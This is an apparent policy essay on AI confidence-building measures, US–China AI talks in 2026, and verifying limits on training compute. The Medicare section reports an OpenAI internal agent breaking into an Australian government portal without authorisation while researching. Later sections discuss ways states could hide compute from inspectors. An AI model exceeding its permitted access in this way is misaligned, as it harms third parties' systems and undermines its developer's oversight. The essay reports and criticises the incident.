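*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They feared, among other things, that a malfunctioning or misused model could lead one state to misread another. They also saw an advantage over other security subjects, because research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals could share some of the former without giving away much of the latter.

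The table sets their proposals against what governments and companies had done by December 2026.

| Proposal | Adoption by December 2026 | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026 | Two rival governments |
| Incident sharing | California and the EU require reports of serious incidents from the largest developers | Companies and their regulators |
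| System cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards | Most leading developers publish them | Companies and the public |
| Watermarks and records of where content came from | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025; many Western companies use a voluntary standard | Companies and their users |
| Joint red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and table-top exercises | Government testing institutes have run joint tests since 2024 | Mainly the United States and its partners |
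| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Britain's institute released its testing software in 2024 | Anyone who wants it |

UNIDIR's work on the subject is aimed more at governments and military uses. Ioana Puscas, its lead researcher in this area, published a framing paper in 2022, followed by studies of the risks, including miscalculation, escalation and the spread of dangerous capabilities. She treats AI as an enabling technology rather than a weapon in itself. This makes notification difficult, because an army can announce a missile launch more easily than a software update that changes how it selects targets. UNIDIR has therefore focused mainly on dialogue and voluntary information exchange. Governments now discuss military AI in several forums, but have not agreed on a global list of AI CBMs like the eight for cyberspace.

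The most widely adopted proposals are those that a company could carry out alone or a government could impose on its own companies. Many of these are useful safety practices, but a system card does little to reassure a foreign defence ministry about a secret military model. The hotline is the only measure in the table that clearly connects rivals. Lewis's criticism of the cyber measures therefore applies to most of the AI measures too.

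In one respect, the Cold War model suits AI better than it suits cyber operations. A spy agency that breaks into a foreign network wants to stay hidden, but a developer whose AI agent breaks in by accident may want the victim to know that nobody ordered it. Embarrassment is a reason to stay quiet, but the developer has no secret operation to protect.

### The Medicare portal

An accident of this kind happened in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme,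 and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months later:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
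| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news moves through the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost thirty-six hours after it arrived. The agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before disclosing the breach, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

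Only OpenAI could have given the first warning, because Australia had not noticed the intrusion. It should have told Services Australia's security staff and the Signals Directorate directly as soon as its team confirmed the breach, and sent the details later. It also had reason to tell the US government, which might have had to answer for an American company's agent inside an ally's computers. It could reasonably have copied the notice to a tip-off inbox, but should not have relied on that inbox alone.

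The threshold for reporting matters as much as the channel. If developers had to report only serious damage, OpenAI could have argued that the breach did not qualify, since it had found no sign that the agent had reached personal data. A requirement to report unauthorised access to a government's systems would have covered it. That seems the better test here, because the agent broke in on its own initiative and Australia could not assess the damage until it knew about the breach. The drawback is that states would receive more reports, many of them trivial, and small states already struggle to answer the messages they get.

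The UN directory would have helped very little. Only governments list contacts in it, and they use it to write to one another, so OpenAI would have had to go through an American agency. Even then, the US government would hardly have needed a UN list to reach Australia, one of its closest intelligence partners. The EU and the Netherlands describe the directory as a tool for states that lack other contacts. It could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it could have shortened the 29 days only if OpenAI had decided to tell the US government. A contact on duty around the clock might have saved some of the last nine days, but a phone call to the Signals Directorate might have done the same.

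The directory would matter more with a different victim. In Nauru, the same few officials often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy, and an American agency might not know whom to call. Nauru told the July plenary that it was committed to joining. If the agent had broken into a Chinese health ministry, investigators there might have traced the intrusion to American computers and suspected US intelligence. A quick official message could have prevented a misunderstanding, but Beijing might not have believed it, because a spy agency caught hacking could also blame a runaway AI agent. To convince Beijing, the Americans would probably have had to share logs of the agent's actions, which could reveal how an unreleased model works.

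### Forecast: which AI measures will be adopted and used

There is about a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, at least sixty governments, including the United States or China, will have named contacts for AI incidents in a shared international directory. Formally extending the UN cyber directory to AI incidents would count, but using it informally for them would not. More than a hundred states joined the cyber directory within about a year, so an AI directory would probably grow quickly once it existed. The main obstacle is American opposition to new UN work on AI, though China could set up a directory through its own organisation.

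Public confirmation that rivals have used such a channel is less likely. There is about a 30 per cent chance that, by the same date, one of the governments involved will confirm that the United States, China or Russia used an agreed channel to notify another of the three about a specific AI incident. A test message or a general complaint would not count. More capable agents will probably cause more incidents worth reporting, but governments may keep the messages secret.

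There is about a 5 per cent chance that the United States and China will by then have agreed to notify each other in advance of large training runs or new military AI systems. Such notice would reveal plans that both countries treat as secret, and no UN cyber agreement contains anything comparable.

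## Direct deals between the leading powers

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents directly, rather than through the UN, and announced it after President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, he and President Obama had announced a pledge against stealing trade secrets by cyber means. That pledge is probably the best-documented case of two rivals promising each other to give up a type of cyber operation.

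In a bilateral deal, each government gives something in return for what the other offers, and can take it back if the other cheats. A multilateral norm, like the eleven in the UN's 2015 report, applies to every state, but states get no particular reward for keeping it.

A deal between two powers can become a norm when other governments ask for the same terms, or when the two powers take their wording to a larger meeting where few states want to oppose it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments then negotiated changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and nearly every state has since joined the treaty.

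### The 2015 pledge

American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole designs and business plans from American companies to help Chinese competitors. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with breaking into Westinghouse, US Steel and other firms. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity.

In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used the trade secrets they stole. This was a more serious threat than charging officers who might never leave China, because a large exporter needs access to dollars and American customers. On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's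 top security official, to Washington for several days of talks. The presidents announced the pledge on 25 September, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to set up a hotline, and to have ministers review progress twice a year.

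The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had privately blamed on China that summer. It also did not clearly cover the theft of a turbine design that could serve both an air force and a state-owned aircraft maker, because coverage depended on the thief's intention. The United States maintained that it never stole secrets for its companies, so by its own account it did not have to change its behavior. China also denied the practice but agreed to stop it, and avoided sanctions during an important visit.

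The wording spread quickly. Xi made a similar promise to Britain in October. Less than eight weeks after the Washington announcement, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in Antalya that no country should conduct or support such theft. Australia and Canada made similar agreements with China in 2017. But the UN's eleven norms still do not include one against commercial theft.

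### Why the break-ins fell

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China and found a marked decline in their successful break-ins. FireEye told Reuters that break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent over two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it.

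The charges against the five officers might explain the decline in Chinese hacking, since the timing fits. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his anti-corruption campaign, which would have made it riskier for officers to hack companies for private profit. At the end of 2015, China created a new military branch that brought many of its cyber units under one command.

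The thefts may also have fallen by less than security companies' counts of break-ins, which include only the ones they notice. The 2014 charges named army officers, whereas later American cases mostly involved people linked to the civilian Ministry of State Security, who were generally harder to catch.

China probably signed because of the threat of sanctions, since Meng's hurried trip came so soon after the newspaper report. The pledge's effect on behaviour is much less clear. It may have helped keep break-ins low after other causes had reduced them.

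### Months or years

Some early evidence supports James Lewis's view that the pledge lasted only months. In October 2015, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the announcement, starting the day after it. American prosecutors later charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies, including Trimble, from which they allegedly stole satellite navigation technology in January 2016. The indictment contained no allegation that the Chinese government ordered the hacking.

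Statements from American intelligence agencies suggest that the pledge held for longer. In their annual threat assessment of February 2018, the agencies still reported that the volume of Chinese cyber activity was significantly lower than before September 2015. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, which would date the breakdown to about the end of 2017. In December 2018, the United States charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to hack companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and a senior Justice Department official said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment.

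The two readings use different tests of whether the pledge held. If a single theft broke it, the pledge may have ended within weeks, although the early attempts could have been operations that nobody had yet called off. If it held for as long as theft stayed well below its old level, it lasted about two years. The second test is more useful for judging an agreement between rivals, because even a government that means to comply may take time to control all its hackers.

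Neither government formally renounced the pledge, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it with China in October 2017. But by then Washington had opened a trade investigation that led to tariffs the following year. Once the United States was penalising Chinese trade anyway, China had less to gain from restraint. China's similar pledges to Britain and the G20 were still of some use, since in December 2018 Britain could accuse China of breaking both.

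### From Geneva to Lima

The US–China AI talks began with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

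The main result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the two governments resumed talks, calls this their only concrete understanding on AI.

The promise required little new from the United States, at least, which had already made the same commitment publicly in 2022 along with Britain and France. Neither side could check the other's compliance, because that would require seeing inside its nuclear command system. The statement was still a useful first step, because China had not previously agreed to it.

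The Geneva talks ended with the change of American president. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Fudan University, Shanghai, 2026) reports that the planned second round never reached the agenda. The two governments then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue, while the technology changed greatly.

### The restart in Beijing and New York

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. As Fudan University observes, this turned attention from what the two governments themselves do with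 AI to a shared threat.

Expectations for the first meeting were low. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion there a first dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

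Attaching AI to the trade talks is useful because they are held often and both presidents care about them, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. The 2014 working group collapsed over criminal charges, and the 2015 pledge broke down as a trade war approached.

Meanwhile, Trump publicly dismissed new rules. On 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Bessent's proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump also claimed that China shared his position, but hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

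### What each government published in September

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
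| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one | Both agreed to establish one |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The U.S. and Chinese accounts differ slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text did not include this claim. The difference may be harmless, but a dialogue on superintelligence could in principle cover only the most advanced systems, and governments that have not agreed on the name may not have agreed on which systems to discuss.

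Officials went further in speech than either passage did. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Bessent had spoken of incidents that affect national security, but the written texts do not limit the channel to such incidents. The Chinese text also recorded an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

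In 2015, by contrast, both governments published the central promise in almost the same words. The 2026 texts also match, but they mostly commit the two sides to keep talking.

### An unwritten agreement in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI, and Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

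A day later, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation".

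These would be very different promises. A drone that picks its own target would break a rule covering all military decisions, but might be acceptable under a rule covering only the launch of major operations, if a general had ordered the campaign. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves hundreds an hour.

A written text might have settled some of this, but neither government seems to have published one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, so for now the agreement is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

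### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date separate from the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there, so officials could count that discussion as the promised exchange. But Bessent had also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is work for specialists, and neither government had publicly confirmed a specialists' meeting by early December.

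The channel does not seem to be working yet either. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it. Neither government has since announced that the channel is open. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert.

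Some of these gaps may be deliberate, because publishing a threshold could show the other side what it can leave unreported. But officials on both sides need to know the threshold, even if the public does not. In an article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical failure could look like an attack.

### Are the conditions of 2015 present?

In 2015, the United States threatened a penalty, the promise was narrow enough for victims to notice some violations, and both presidents were closely involved. Only the presidents' involvement clearly holds today. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their attention produced the channel within about four months of the Beijing summit. But that attention is less reliable than it looks, given Trump's hostility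 to guardrails and what happened to the Geneva talks after Biden left office.

In 2015, China could avoid the sanctions by making a promise, but a similar penalty is largely missing now. The United States has leverage because China wants advanced chips, and the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But Washington has tied chip controls mainly to keeping its technological lead, so reporting incidents promptly would neither restore China's access nor protect it from further restrictions.

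American leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip it may buy under licence, as it tried to develop its own. The Chinese government could also threaten penalties, such as withholding rare earths, but it has not publicly tied these to AI safety either.

Some breaches of the 2026 commitments would be easier to detect than others. No outsider can see whether a human approved a nuclear launch plan, or how much thought an officer gave to a target list. A failure to report an AI incident is easier to detect, but only if the victim traces the intrusion or the story leaks. By contrast, thousands of companies were looking for violations of the trade-secrets pledge, and security firms were eager to publish what they found.

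An agreement on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would resemble the 2015 pledge much more closely. A White House memorandum in 2026 accused actors based mainly in China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". American developers can look for suspicious traffic in their own records, and Washington could threaten the companies responsible with sanctions. Similar conditions made the 2015 pledge possible, but they suit commercial disputes better than safety. A deal on distillation would mainly protect American business and do little to reduce severe risks from AI.

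### Two powers first, or everyone together

The case for starting with the United States and China is mostly practical: they have nearly all the leading AI developers, and neither will accept limits that the other escapes. Two governments can also find a narrow shared interest more easily than 193 can. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" even between these two, and prefers limited steps such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. If the scholar is right, a detailed agreement among all states has very little chance.

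Other governments object that the two powers could settle matters that affect everyone. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, and its complaint suits Beijing's campaign against American chip controls. The worry is still reasonable, because in May Bessent said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". That would leave other governments to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

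The United States and China also could not limit computing power on their own. They would need the help of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make the most advanced chips or the machines and materials for them. And a channel between Washington and Beijing would have done nothing for Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government portals in June 2026.

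Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries instead begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add ways to verify them and a global alert system. This would give more states a say, but it would require consensus, which has always been difficult in the cyber talks. Trump had also told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

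The case for a two-power deal is stronger for limits on training or military use than for incident reporting. Incidents can harm any country, and reporting them does not require anyone to give up a capability. The 1967 nuclear drafts show that starting with two powers need not shut out other states, though the disarmament promise those states won has disappointed most of them. How much say other states have depends largely on whether the two powers bring them the agreement while its terms are still open.

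### Forecast: whether the US–China undertakings last and spread

The AI incident channel has about a 50 per cent chance of being in service at the end of 2028, meaning that both governments have confirmed it is open and neither has announced a suspension. A channel takes few resources to maintain, and Trump, who agreed to it, is due to remain in office until January 2029. But the Geneva talks lapsed after a single meeting, and China tends to suspend contacts during disputes, as it did with several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

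There is about a 25 per cent chance that either the G20 leaders or the General Assembly, acting without a vote, will adopt one of the US–China undertakings as a commitment for all their members by the end of 2029. Human control over nuclear use, human involvement in major military decisions and notification of AI incidents would each count, but a text that only welcomed the bilateral talks would not. The G20 adopted the 2015 pledge less than eight weeks after it was made, but the American government then wanted other countries to take it up.

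## How far the comparison with cyber holds

The forecasts so far rest on an argument by analogy, which is easier to test when its premises are written out:

1. The same states face each other over AI as over cyberspace.
2. Both technologies have civilian and military uses and belong mostly to private companies.
3. Breaches are hard to prove.
4. A state that restrains itself gives up an advantage to its rivals.
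5. The danger is not grave enough to force serious bargaining.

If all five hold, the AI talks should end much as the cyber talks did, in broad voluntary promises that take years to negotiate and that states often break.

Rivalry and private ownership are not enough to support that conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they limited their nuclear weapons, and private companies owned much of the chemical industry when governments agreed to inspect it. So the analogy depends mainly on the premises about proof, advantage and danger.

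### Familiar governments and a less committed United States

Nearly all the governments that matter in AI diplomacy took part in the cyber talks, but their influence has changed. Russia, which shaped every stage of those talks, has few advanced AI models to bargain with. American policy has also changed.

*Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026) describes the American role in cyber diplomacy as "institutional continuity without institutional leadership". The United States has not changed its positions on a treaty or on existing law, but in January 2026 it withdrew from dozens of organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which it had helped to set up. Painter used to coordinate cyber policy at the State Department, so he may overrate what American diplomats achieved. Still, he and Pawlak make a plausible case that American leadership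 held the Western group together and produced workable deals with Russia and China.

The United States can neglect the cyber norms without undoing them because states agreed on them years ago, but there is no comparable agreement on AI. The cyber record also comes mostly from a period when American governments put effort into UN talks, so it is probably too optimistic a guide to what the UN can achieve on AI under the present administration.

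### A few very large owners

Governments have never been comfortable with companies in the cyber talks. James Lewis, writing for RUSI, recalls a 2013 dinner that a large American technology company organised for the UN experts. The host asked whether any of the negotiators wanted to speak, and nobody did.

Ownership in AI is private too, but much more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A few skilled people can build a cyber weapon almost anywhere, but a limit on training the most capable models would affect only a small number of firms. That makes the limit easier to apply, though such large firms are also well placed to lobby against it.

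### What outsiders can see of a training run

Intruders can break into a power company with ordinary computers and a stolen password, working from an office that looks like any other. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has used satellite images and public permits to track thirteen large American sites that hold about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide.

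Much less public information is available on China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, includes only three Chinese sites among eighty-six and explains that open sources cannot confirm more. American intelligence agencies presumably know of others, but they would have to reveal some of what they know to persuade anyone else of a breach.

How easily a data center can be detected also depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what an observer could notice if nobody tried to hide the building, and identifies cooling equipment as the main sign. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

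| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a building this small | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | Close to none |

The 10,000-chip boundary comes largely from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, so they may be able to detect sites with fewer than 10,000 chips.

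An agency could also place inspectors at chip factories to track new chips to their buyers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because so few firms can make the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the memory.

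Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is high, because a single site with about 100,000 chips would seriously breach most proposed limits.

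Even if inspectors find every chip, they still have to learn what the chips are doing. From orbit, a data centre that is training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent kinds of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
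- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many staff know of a violation and how loyal those staff are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power readings alone are weak evidence of how much computing took place.

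Scher and Thiergart answer that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if governments dropped their sovereignty objections to letting them in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a cruder fallback, which is to switch off chips whose use nobody can check.

### Cheaper training, published weights and hidden sites

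All of this assumes that dangerous training needs a lot of hardware, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and 1,000 in a few years, a violator could train it in a building that looks like a supermarket instead of a conspicuous one. Developers can also train a large model without ever releasing it, then distil it into a smaller one that stays below the limit.

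The chips don't all have to be in one place, either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that reduce how much data chips must exchange, which lets a developer spread a training run across distant sites or volunteers' computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. The computing they used had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still doubts that small companies and volunteers will assemble enough chips to catch up this decade.

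A government would have less trouble assembling them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out larger concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised building on land.

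Published weights are a different problem because they put the finished model beyond the reach of inspectors. Once a developer posts them online, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run the model. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of forty-three studies, that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors can still account for enriched uranium, but they cannot recall weights after publication.

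So the premise that breaches are hard to prove is weaker for AI than for cyberspace, but only for promises to limit training compute. A limit on the largest training runs would probably be easier to verify than any of the eleven cyber norms, at least for the next few years. A promise not to use a model for cyberattacks would be about as hard to verify as norm (f), since it concerns the same attacks. Baker and colleagues also caution that verifying that a model stayed under a computing limit does not show that it is safe.

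### What restraint costs, and who gets hurt

A state that renounces cyber operations loses intelligence and a wartime option, while one that renounces more capable AI may lose military power and a large part of its future economy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and commercial competition would each keep AI development going even if governments ended the other. The commercial stakes are large, as Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind.

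A state gives up less by holding back if it can see its rival doing the same, so better verification would weaken this premise too. But even a verified freeze would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months, though some later estimates are shorter. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

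But AI also gives states a selfish reason for restraint that hardly exists in cyberspace. A successful cyber operation harms the target without harming the attacker's country, although NotPetya also reached Russian companies by accident. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could do great damage in the developer's own country.

Suppose a government expects a further training run to bring a gain *G*, and believes there is a probability *p* that the run will cause its own country a loss *L*. Ignoring its rivals for the moment, it should hold back if

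*p* × *L* > *G*

A successful cyber operation causes almost no loss at home, so a government almost never has a reason to stop. With AI, even a small probability of such a loss might be reason enough. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, the break-even probability is 0.1 per cent. Two governments that have read the same research might put the risk at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, in which case the first should stop and the second should carry on.

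Rivals make this harder, because a country that stops can still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a country that stops alone may then put itself at a disadvantage and gain very little safety. The government that estimates 1 per cent therefore needs the other government to stop too, and has to persuade it to change its estimate or offer it something else.

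### Does a grave enough danger force serious talks?

Lewis argues that the cyber talks have been shallow mainly because cyber operations threaten no state's existence. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 started a long series of connected negotiations between the superpowers on nuclear weapons, space and conventional forces, but cyberattacks have never frightened leaders in the same way. Heads of state deplore them in their yearly UN speeches but propose little, and the main adversaries have had no regular security dialogue for more than a decade.

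The argument fits the cyber record well, but states have sometimes accepted real restraint without an existential threat. They banned chemical weapons, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms, so states lost relatively little by giving them up. Lewis himself mentions the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which exporting states promise not to spread missile technology. Like the cyber norms, this promise is voluntary, but members have seldom broken it, which he attributes to their shared view of the danger.

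A terrible danger is not enough to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. In one account that Hatz summarises, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Rivals seem to bargain seriously when they both believe that the danger outweighs what they would give up. An existential threat makes that belief more likely but not certain.

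For AI, then, the size of the risk matters less than whether Washington and Beijing agree about it, and so far they do not. Hatz finds that several scholars contrast today's disagreement over AI with the shared alarm after 1945. Baker and colleagues call the view that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war "debated". The Bletchley summit declaration referred to "catastrophic" harm, but the later New Delhi declaration did not mention risk. In September 2026, Trump dismissed new guardrails while Xi called for human control.

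Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would fear AI roughly as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a public statement by leading AI figures in both countries. The assumption is fair for designing a treaty, but it doesn't explain how governments would come to share that fear, since a scientist who signs a statement gives up much less than a state that accepts a limit. By contrast, President Kennedy, who was making the decisions during the Cuban crisis, reportedly put the chance that it would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher.

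Opinion could change quickly. Baker and colleagues imagine a terrorist attack carried out with AI, a near miss, or experiments that give clear evidence of severe danger, and recall how fast rivals cooperated after the September 2001 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis. These events would probably affect governments differently. A terrorist attack would strengthen the case for keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, which both governments already favour, but give neither much reason to limit its own. A model that its developer struggled to shut down would be closer to the Cuban crisis, especially if it caused damage in both countries. However, a leader newly convinced of AI's power might instead decide that coming second is the greater danger and speed up.

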